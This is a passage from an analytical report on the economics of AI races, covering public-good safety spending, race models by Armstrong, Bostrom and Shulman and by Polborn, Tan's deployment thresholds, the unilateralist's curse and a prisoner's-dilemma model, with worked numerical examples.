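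Some safety work helps every developer. If one company publishes a better way to detect deception in AI models, its rivals can use it too. Suppose all safety spending in the example is of this kind, so the two actors share one risk that depends on their total safety spending.

Actor 1, the more concerned of the two, still spends 4.6 to bring the risk to its preferred level of 2 percent. At that level, another unit of spending by actor 2 would save it only 0.2, so actor 2 spends nothing and free-rides on actor 1's spending.

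This is hard on actor 1, but the combined costs are only 0.5 percent above the lowest possible level, compared with 46 percent when each actor could protect only its own system. The planner would lower the shared risk only from 2 percent to 1.7 percent.

A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this idea to military alliances. They concluded that allies devote too few resources to their common purpose and that larger members pay more than their proportional share, and supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations. The argument came from Mancur Olson's earlier work on small groups, in which, according to Shimizu's survey *Economics of Alliances* (2015), the member who values the good most tends to pay a disproportionate part of the cost.

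The evidence from alliances is disputed. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, written more than twenty years after Olson and Zeckhauser's article, sets out the case against their thesis and finds its meaning still in doubt. The result is also hard to apply to AI. The largest member of an alliance can usually afford to pay for the others, but the actor most worried about AI may be a small country or a modest company that cannot fund the world's safety research.

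Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that under weak conditions a game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium, and that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors leaves total contributions unchanged. If one contributor gives another a million dollars, the recipient puts a million more into the pool and the giver puts in a million less. Larger transfers change the total because they change who contributes.

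Bergstrom and colleagues also asked how far government provision crowds out private contributions. In the example, it crowds them out completely until government spending passes 4.6. Up to that point, each unit that a government outside the game spends on shared safety leads actor 1 to spend one unit less, so the risk stays at 2 percent. A public research budget for work that companies already do may therefore achieve less than its size suggests.

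Knowledge of what goes wrong is also a public good, so an actor can free-ride by waiting for others to produce it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, which can lead to too little entry rather than a race to enter.

### When the least careful actor determines the risk

In a third arrangement, only the lowest level of care counts. Economists call this a weakest-link good. A typical example is a flood wall that several landowners build in sections. According to *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), Jack Hirshleifer found in 1983 that people provide considerably more of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good. Free-riding is pointless because anyone who contributes less lowers the level for everyone.

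Hirshleifer's good news depends heavily on how alike the actors are. Suppose that the shared risk in the example depends on whichever actor spends less. Actor 2 will not go beyond 1.4, and actor 1 gains nothing by going further alone, so the risk is at best 10 percent. (Any lower common level of spending is also an equilibrium, since neither actor gains by moving first. Hirshleifer argued that people would naturally settle on the best one.)

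The table compares the three arrangements for two pairs of actors. The combined loss is 120 for each pair, but actor 1 bears most of it in one pair, while the two actors share it equally in the other.

| How spending lowers the risk | Total risk, losses of 100 and 20 | Total risk, losses of 60 and 60 | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each actor protects its own system | 12% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
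| All spending goes into one pool | 2% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Only the lower spending counts | 10% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Unequal concern makes the world safer if safety is pooled, because the most concerned actor sets the level, but more dangerous in the other two arrangements. When concern differs, models that assume identical actors therefore overstate the danger if safety is pooled and understate it otherwise. Real developers provide more than one kind of safety. The research they publish is pooled, while the weeks a company spends testing a model before release mostly protect against that model alone.

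### What a prize adds

A prize gives an actor more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to spend more on safety. But if safety work slows the actor down, the prize is also a reason to spend less on safety and race for it.

Adding a prize of 40 to the earlier case, in which each actor protects its own system, shows both effects. If the actors spend equally on safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning the prize.

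| | Risk from actor 1's system | Risk from actor 2's system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 2.0% | 10.0% | 12% |
| Prize, and safety does not affect who wins | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7% |
| Each extra unit of safety lowers the chance of winning by 2.5 points | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| Each extra unit lowers it by 10 points | 7.1% | 17.1% | 24% |

When safety spending doesn't put the prize at risk, adding a prize halves the risk from the less concerned actor, which previously had little to lose. With a moderate safety tax, the incentive to cut safety spending to win the prize roughly cancels this effect. With a heavy tax, the total risk is twice what it was without a prize, and even actor 1, with 100 at stake, accepts more than three times the risk it did before. Gan similarly divides the motive to race into discounting, the hazard externality and the contest.

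### The founding model of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later papers on AI races extend or dispute. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels do not affect the risk.

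The number μ measures how much ability matters relative to taking risks. Dropping all precautions always adds 1 to a team's score, which is ten times the largest possible gap in ability when μ is 0.1. When μ is 5, ability usually decides the race.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. When enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and when it is 0, the team does not mind who wins.

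An actor's enmity falls as its concern about catastrophe rises. If an actor gains V by winning, loses L in a catastrophe and gets nothing when a rival wins safely, its enmity is V/(V + L). The two developers in this report's first example had a prize of 100 and a loss of 200, so their enmity was one third. If the loss rises to 300, enmity falls to a quarter. An actor can therefore have low enmity because it greatly fears catastrophe, even if it has no goodwill towards its rivals.

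The easiest case to solve is when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its level by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing, because the team gets s if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n.

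The gain and the cost are equal when s·e/μ = 1/n, so the equilibrium safety level is

s = μ/(en)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of one third, s is 0.6, and the probability of disaster is 40 percent. If every team's loss rises from 200 to 300, the probability falls to 20 percent. At 400 it is zero.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams take more risk than strong ones because they need to in order to compete. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level, it isn't worthwhile for the second team to cut its own precautions to catch up. The leader is therefore less cautious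 when its lead is small, which makes a close race very dangerous.

Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

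Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model, but the race can be safer when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of only 0.5, the risk is 67 percent in the first case and 78 percent in the second.

The result has two weaknesses as a guide to policy. First, it is hard to keep teams ignorant of their own position. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought such ignorance was a fair description of AI research, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that has since trained and tested several generations of models knows much more about its position. Second, secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

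The other weakness is the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines contests that differ in decisiveness, the extent to which a lead in capability settles who wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is high, and it improves welfare if decisiveness is low. Discovering that they are nearly level can lead two actors to cut corners on safety, but a small advantage is worth less if the result is partly luck. The race also becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety, because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the consequences.

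Enmity is easier to change than ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds a commercial method, in which companies promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose that the companies pledge half, and that they regard money going to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge then multiplies enmity by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, so an enmity of 0.8 becomes 0.5. A company leading by 0.4 would raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed, which removes the temptation to let others sign first. Bova, Müller and Harack acknowledge that it would still be worthless if the winner became powerful enough to ignore it.

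### Teams with unequal enmity

These results all assume that every team has the same enmity and considers a disaster equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but do not work it out. With two ignorant teams, the unequal case is simple enough to solve from their assumptions.

Suppose μ is 1, and one team has an enmity of 1 and the other 0.5. Two teams as hostile as the first would each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50 percent probability of disaster, while two like the second would choose complete safety and face no risk. When the hostile team competes against the milder one, it chooses a safety level of about 0.68 and the milder team chooses about 0.78. The hostile team wins 60 percent of the time, and the probability of disaster is about 28 percent.

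The milder team takes risks that it would never take against an equally mild team, but the hostile team becomes safer. The milder team's caution makes the hostile team more likely to win, so the hostile team has more to lose by making its own AI dangerous. In this model, a careful actor improves its rival's behaviour a little, whereas in the pooled example actor 1's spending gave actor 2 a reason to spend nothing.

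Polborn's model is less encouraging. Players choose how powerful to make their systems, and catastrophe follows if any system exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The risk therefore depends only on the most powerful system. A player that holds back further than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anybody safer. So in every equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all hold back equally, even if they value victory very differently. The best level of restraint they can sustain depends only on the player who values victory most.

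Polborn describes each player's stake with π, the value of winning divided by the loss from catastrophe. A player with a π of 0.1 would accept a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe for a ten-point increase in the chance of winning. Polborn's historical example of a π of zero is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton's first reaction was that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity. He later agreed to go ahead if the odds of such a catastrophe were below about three in a million.

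Suppose risk rises in proportion to power, and a player 10 percent stronger than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time. If both players have a π of 0.01, the best equilibrium has a catastrophe risk of 0.7 percent. If one of them has a π of 0.1, both face a risk of 6.7 percent, including the more careful player. If being 10 percent stronger instead gives a 95 percent chance of winning, the risk is about 42 percent, even though neither player values victory at more than a tenth of what it would lose.

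The result depends on restraint having no downside except lost power. Polborn notes that if players must pay to make their systems more powerful, those who care much less about winning may stay behind the leaders. The result also depends on all the systems sharing one danger threshold. If each system has a separate chance of failing, a careful developer still removes its own part of the risk, as in the first example of this section.

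### Whether more rivals make the race worse

The models give different results for how the number of competitors affects risk. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams always increase the danger if teams know nobody's capability or everybody's. If each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

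In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two players, at least if no player values victory more than it fears catastrophe. With a π of 0.1 and the milder contest, the risk is 6.7 percent with two players, 6.1 percent with three and about 4.7 percent with five. Polborn's formula gives 2.6 percent for ten players, but this is too low because the formula ensures only that no player would gain from a small departure from the agreed restraint. At that level, a player would gain by nearly doubling its system's power. Ruling out large departures as well gives about 3.4 percent, so the risk still falls as players join, but more slowly than the formula implies.

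The disagreement comes from whether a competitor's own recklessness can still harm it when it loses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with ignorant teams, a team's recklessness affects the risk of catastrophe only if that team wins. With ten teams instead of two, each team wins a fifth as often, so its expected harm from cutting safety is a fifth as large, while the cut raises its chance of winning by the same amount. In Polborn's model, the most powerful system can cause the catastrophe whoever wins the contest, so the expected harm from recklessness stays almost constant as rivals are added. The gain from recklessness shrinks, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

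A regulator deciding whether to allow two AI companies to merge would therefore need to know whether the danger comes from the winning system alone or from any frontier system, which the regulator can't determine from either model.

### Speed, safety and the size of the industry

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors than Polborn's earlier work. It models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the probability of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

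Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also identify a critical market size above which the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet firms keep racing. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda, quoted by the policy school where both work (UChicago Harris, 2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

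An invented example shows how this can be rational. The prize is worth 100 and each firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, so achieving AGI is worthwhile only if the risk is below one third. The risk is 20 percent with two firms, 28 percent with three and 36 percent with four. The critical market size is therefore three, because the expected value of achieving AGI is 16 with three firms and −8 with four. A firm in the four-firm race has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects to lose 56. If it dropped out and the risk stayed at 36 percent, it would expect to lose 72. It would leave only if its departure cut the risk by more than 8 percentage points. In this example, leaving cuts the risk by exactly 8 points, to 28 percent, so the firm is indifferent. If leaving cut the risk by slightly less, all four firms would race even though achieving AGI would have a negative expected value.

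The critical size also determines whether giving firms more resources helps. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a small industry they can also make it safer, because a firm with something worth protecting can put more into both safety and speed. Past the critical size, extra resources raise the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore do not recommend a general tax or limit on computing power. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

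These findings concern the number of firms and their resources, not differences in how much they fear a catastrophe. Two of the proposed remedies, however, involve a developer that behaves more cautiously than the rest. In one, a private firm commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety. According to UChicago Harris, if the commitment is convincing, the firm's competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The remedy therefore depends on rivals believing the commitment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that a static race like Armstrong and colleagues' leaves out whether rivals can observe each other and coordinate over time, and they describe Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model as an enriched version of the same static game.

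The other remedy is a cautious public developer, a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. It can reduce the danger by sometimes winning in place of a less careful firm and by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding such a developer can improve welfare in some environments.

The public project also adds a competitor, which could lead firms to race harder and offset some of its direct benefit. Suppose that two firms would each build an AGI with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and that only the winner's system matters. A public developer whose system carries a 5 percent risk then enters and wins a third of the time. If the firms do not change their behaviour, the total risk falls from 30 to about 22 percent. If they race harder, the project still lowers the total risk as long as the risk from each firm's system stays below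 42.5 percent.

To lower the risk, a public developer would have to be fast enough to win sometimes, or at least to be a serious competitor. If it never wins and its rivals ignore it, the risk remains 30 percent. If the danger comes from the most reckless system at the frontier, as in Polborn's earlier model, the private systems can still cause the catastrophe even when the public developer wins. In that case, the public developer helps only if it persuades the private firms to hold back.

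## When to deploy, and how fear of a careless rival can speed up a cautious actor

An actor that has set its safety budget still has to decide when to deploy. Waiting leaves more time for safety research, but a rival may deploy first. Tan's model of two states isolates this choice. In it, both states can be driven to deploy at an expected loss, and the state that fears catastrophe more can deploy sooner.

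### Leading and following

The first state to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of a safely deployed system. It fluctuates over time and tends to grow as the technology improves.
- π is the probability that the system is safe. Tan assumes that it rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly.
- D is the loss that each state suffers in a catastrophe.
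- I is the cost of deploying.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.

The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. A state deploys as soon as it would rather lead than follow. As the first section explained, the expected catastrophe loss, here (1 − π)D, cancels in this comparison. What remains is the deployment threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

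Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10, each state would lose 50 in a catastrophe, and the system is safe with probability 0.75. The threshold is then 10/0.75, or about 13.3.

The method comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), which studies firms racing to adopt an invention. With two firms, the threat of being beaten makes adoption earlier, until leading and following are worth the same. Fudenberg and Tirole found that this equality does not generally hold with more than two firms. Tan is right that the catastrophe loss would still cancel between any pair of players, but the deployment date could differ.

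At 13.3, deployment is a bad bet. The leader breaks even only when its own payoff reaches zero, at

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

which is 22.5/0.75, or 30. Tan calls the band between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If V is 20, for example, a state that deploys expects to lose 7.5, and a state that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 12.5. Both would get zero if neither deployed, but neither can secure that result alone.

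If D doubles to 100, the break-even threshold rises to 46.7 while the deployment threshold stays at 13.3, so the width of the band doubles from 16.7 to 33.3. (The width is the break-even threshold minus the deployment threshold. Tan's third proposition has the subtraction the wrong way round, but the conclusion that the band widens with D is correct.)

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back and deters its enemy survives. It gets zero instead of sharing in a catastrophe, so D no longer cancels out. With the same numbers, a first strike would be attractive only above 30, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

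In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan puts the conclusion more strongly, writing that the rational move is to "ignore the risk". The model supports ignoring only the size of the loss. Its probability still matters, because the deployment threshold would rise from 13.3 to 20 if the probability of a safe system fell from 0.75 to 0.5.

The article also says states regard defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The payoffs above leave this out, since a surviving follower loses only the prize. If being dominated by a rival lowered a state's payoff by a further 5, its deployment threshold would fall by 5, to 8.3. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing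 control of AI.

### A rival that seems less safe

So far both states have been equally safe. Now suppose that a state rates its own system 0.8 likely to be safe and its rival's only 0.7. The catastrophe losses no longer cancel, because the state expects to lose 10 if it leads and 15 if it follows. The difference of 5 is the saviour premium from the first section. With the winner taking everything, the deployment threshold becomes

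V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

which is (10 − 5)/0.8, or 6.25. If D is 100, the premium is 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, and the state would deploy at any positive value.

| Loss D | Break-even threshold | Deployment threshold, rival equally safe | Deployment threshold, rival thought less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
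| 100 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

Greater concern about the size of the loss therefore makes an actor without a rival more cautious and an actor with a distrusted rival hastier, as the two outer columns show. Greater concern also slows an actor that thinks its rival is safer. For example, a state that rates itself 0.7 and its rival 0.8 would deploy at 21.4 if D were 50, and at 28.6 if D were 100.

Tan observes that the heads of several AI companies justify moving fast by claiming to be more careful than their rivals. Two actors can both believe this about themselves, but at most one can be right. Suppose that each rates itself 0.8 and the other 0.7, when both are really 0.75. At a value of 6.25, each expects to lose 15 whether it leads or follows, so it is on the verge of deploying. Its true expected loss is 17.8 if it leads and 12.5 if it follows.

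The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar decision, as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

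Tan also concludes that "warning shots", limited AI disasters that might frighten governments, would not slow the race enough. If such a disaster only persuades states that a catastrophe would be worse, it leaves the deployment threshold unchanged when they trust each other's safety and lowers it when they don't. But a disaster would probably also make states think that AI is less safe. If the state in the example lowered both its ratings by 0.2, to 0.6 and 0.5, its threshold would rise from 6.25 to 8.3. A warning shot could therefore slow the race even if the payoffs stayed the same, though Tan may be right that the effect would be too small.

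### The planner's threshold and two ways to reach it

Tan's planner, who counts the catastrophe loss twice, deploys when the two states' combined payoff is positive, which requires

V = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

In the example, this is 35/0.75, or about 46.7. A state that resisted the race and waited until it broke even at 30 would still deploy too early. At a value of 40, the leader would gain 7.5, but the follower would lose 12.5.

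The planner considers only the two states. If a catastrophe would also cause a loss of 500 to the rest of the world, which gained nothing from a safe system, the threshold would be 213. The benchmark also omits the value of waiting for better safety research, which Tan leaves for future work. A planner who could wait might reasonably delay deployment even above the 46.7 threshold.

Making the leader liable for unsafe deployment can raise the deployment threshold. If the leader must pay a penalty with probability 1 − π, the penalty appears in its payoff but not in the follower's, so it does not cancel. Tan shows that a penalty of 2D, or 100 in the example, raises the threshold to the planner's 46.7. A smaller penalty raises it proportionally less, so a penalty of 50 raises it to 30.

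No court could collect a penalty after human extinction, so Tan proposes that states or companies put up the money before deployment, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed. In the formula, the leader pays the penalty only some of the time, so the example requires a penalty of 100. A deposit of 25 would be enough if a leader that skipped certification were certain to lose it. Tan acknowledges that no one could afford a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe and suggests the rule mainly for smaller disasters.

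The other way is to share the prize. Tan finds that the deployment threshold reaches the planner's level when the follower's share is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

or 36 percent in the example. At that share, leader and follower both break even exactly when the planner would deploy. Liability alone has a less comfortable result. With the penalty of 100, each state expects to lose 12.5 at the moment of deployment, and the expected penalty payments of 25 balance the account.

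The required share rises towards half as D grows, but it should stay below half. A follower that receives half the prize gains as much as the leader without paying for deployment, so each state would wait for the other, however valuable and safe the system became. Tan thinks it is wise to err towards too large a share, because delay only postpones gains whereas a catastrophe is permanent. This overlooks the permanent losses from delay on which Bostrom bases his case for an earlier launch. Prize-sharing, like the windfall clause, also depends on the winner keeping its promise.

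*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on these two proposals with a voluntary scheme that uses part of the surplus from the race to speed up safety research. In the example, raising the probability of a safe system from 0.75 to 0.9 would lower the deployment threshold to 11.1 and the break-even threshold to 16.7. States would deploy slightly sooner, but the band between the two thresholds would shrink from 16.7 to 5.6.

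### If waiting delays the rival too

The cancellation depends on what would happen if a state waited. Tan compares leading now with following now, as if the rival would deploy at the same moment with an equally safe system. If the rival would deploy later, it would have more time for safety research, and the follower's expected loss would be smaller.

Suppose research halves the risk every five years. This fits Tan's safety function and gives the example's 25 percent risk after ten years. A state that waits still loses the race, but it delays the rival's deployment. The threshold for deploying is now (I + ΔD)/π, where Δ is the fall in risk during the delay.

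| If one state waits, the rival deploys | Risk when the rival deploys | Deployment threshold, D = 50 | Deployment threshold, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 25% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One year later | 21.8% | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Five years later | 12.5% | 21.7 | 30 |
| Never | 0% | 30 | 46.7 |

D appears in every row except the first. In those rows, a larger loss makes the state deploy later, as common sense suggests, though the effect is small when the delay is only a year. The calculation also disfavours waiting, because it assumes that a state that waits has no chance of winning later.

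Delay shrinks the saviour premium in the same way. A state that rates its own safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 should compare its safety now with its rival's when the rival would deploy. If the rival's risk also halves every five years, it falls from 30 to 20 percent in about three years. A cautious state whose rival is three years from deploying therefore has no safety reason to deploy first today.

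Timing also depends on the order in which the states become willing to deploy, because a state that would rather lead than follow can still wait until its rival is about to move. Suppose both states agree that one is 0.8 safe and the other 0.7. The less safe state would not deploy until V reached 21.4, so the safer one can wait until just before then. If both were 0.75 safe, they would deploy when V reached 13.3. An agreed difference in safety can therefore slow deployment, whereas the saviour premium speeds it up when each state thinks it is the safer one.

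*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that waiting would delay a rival. A state that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is impossible, so expecting a race can cause one. A state that holds back also keeps other means of influencing its opponent, including cooperation and deterrence. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race, which is roughly Tan's assumption, because it considers that certainty unrealistic. As evidence that no race was under way in 2025, it cites low government investment in frontier systems, the movement of talent between countries and the free release of many leading models. The past year's events have weakened that evidence, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

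They also doubt that the winner would take everything. A small lead may not bring military dominance, because weapons take time to manufacture and rivals can steal or copy a leading model. If the follower could expect a fifth of the prize, the deployment threshold in the example would rise from 13.3 to 22.2 without any treaty.

Monitoring could show a state how much time it has. Tan expects a leader that can verify its rival is years behind to ignore the race for a while and work on safety. Near the end of the race, however, a lagging state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

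Fear of starting a race can even make competitors slower than a lone firm. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that may each start researching the same patentable invention. The patent's value fluctuates, and the first firm to make the discovery gets all of it. Once one firm starts, the other has reason to start sooner than it otherwise would. Each firm foresees this and may prefer not to start. The table applies Weeds's formulas to two invented cases, with an interest rate of 5 percent. Each figure is the patent value at which a firm invests, as a multiple of the cost of research.

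| | Discovery rate 20% a year, volatility 20% | Discovery rate 5% a year, volatility 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lone firm | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| First of two rivals, if they race | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Both rivals, if they hold back together | Not an equilibrium | 12.8 |

In the first case, the head start is so valuable that one firm always moves first. In the second, racing and holding back are both equilibria, but both firms do better by holding back. Weeds describes moving first here as "attack as a means of defence". Fudenberg and Tirole had earlier found that late adoption by both firms is an equilibrium when the gain from moving first is small enough.

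Weeds's model has no catastrophe, and the slower firm can still win after the faster one has started. In Tan's model the first deployment ends the contest, so the leader need not fear a rival's reaction. The comparison is therefore more useful for earlier steps, such as starting a crash programme, than for deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face a catastrophe and do adjust their speed to each other, and a higher hazard favours pacing over racing.

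### When the most optimistic actor decides

Tan describes the saviour premium as a formal version of the "unilateralist's curse", a term from Bostrom and colleagues. The curse arises when several actors could each carry out a project that affects everyone. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead.

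All the actors in this model want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are right on average. Suppose that a project is harmful and that each actor has a probability p of misjudging it as beneficial. If N actors judge independently, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly favouring deployment, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent with five actors and 88 percent with twenty. As the group grows, the average judgement becomes more reliable, but the most favourable judgement, which determines whether deployment happens, moves further from the truth.

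Changing who decides can remove most of the problem. The table assumes each of the five actors also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project.

| Rule | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any actor may go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen actor decides | 10% | 10% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the same curse in reverse, which Bostrom and colleagues illustrate with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. They propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position becomes less willing to act alone. It might share information with the others, accept a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. It could also demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. A careful bidder at an auction similarly bids less than their estimate, because the winner is usually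 whoever overestimated most. In their worked example, where the typical error is 1, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four.

These figures assume that the actors' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same study, they would err together, and the chance of a harmful project going ahead would fall back to 10 percent. AI developers read much of the same research, so their errors are probably related, but their commercial interests may also bias all of them towards going ahead.

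Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, that much progress came from people who defied the majority, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have had too much conformity for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further and argues that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress in most fields. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, on the grounds that people already understand the dangers there. A commenter on the post adds that the argument for the curse assumes a shared aim, which Galileo and the Church, for instance, did not have.

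Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expects the curse to be most harmful where no later safeguards exist. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials are there to catch the dangers. Such safeguards are most likely to be missing when disasters are rare, regulation is weak and the technology is new. Armstrong thought in 2016 that future AI would combine all three.

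### Why the saviour premium is a different problem

The unilateralist's curse and the saviour premium can both lead a well-meaning actor to deploy too soon, but for different reasons. The curse takes effect when an actor is too optimistic about the project, whose value Bostrom and colleagues assume is the same whoever carries it out. The saviour premium exists only because an actor thinks the value depends on who carries out the project. That actor may expect its own project to be a disaster and deploy only because it expects worse from its rival.

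A larger catastrophe also has opposite effects in the two models. In the model with a typical error of 1, if everyone learns that a harmful project's true value is −2 rather than −1, the chance that at least one of five actors mistakenly goes ahead drops from 58 to 11 percent. In Tan's model, learning that D is worse than expected makes a distrustful actor deploy sooner.

The two problems need different remedies. Persuading an optimist that AI is dangerous helps against the curse but can make the saviour premium worse. The premium shrinks when rivals have reason to trust each other's safety. In the earlier example, if the state that rated itself 0.8 shared its safety methods with its rival and therefore rated the rival 0.8 too, its deployment threshold would rise from 6.25 to 12.5.

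The two problems can also occur together. Imagine five equally careful developers, each with a 10 percent chance of overrating its own safety enough to think it must deploy before the others. The chance that at least one does so is again 41 percent. A developer about to deploy because it believes it is the safest should discount that belief, because the developer that most overrates its own safety is the most likely to be in that position.

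## Whether to pause when the rival fears catastrophe less

In Tan's model, the states are already racing, and each decides only when to deploy. But states must first choose whether to race at all. If the loss they fear is small, both end up in a race that neither can leave on its own. If it is larger, they can pause together, provided each trusts the other to do so. In some models, a state that fears a large enough loss pauses whatever its rival does. When the two states fear different losses, the outcome often depends on the less worried one.

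### From a race to a problem of trust

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between steady and accelerated development of AGI. Accelerating means giving less attention to risk. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c when AGI arrives.

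Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The table shows one country's expected payoff when c is low and when it is high.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Steady | 66 | 46 |
| Steady | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

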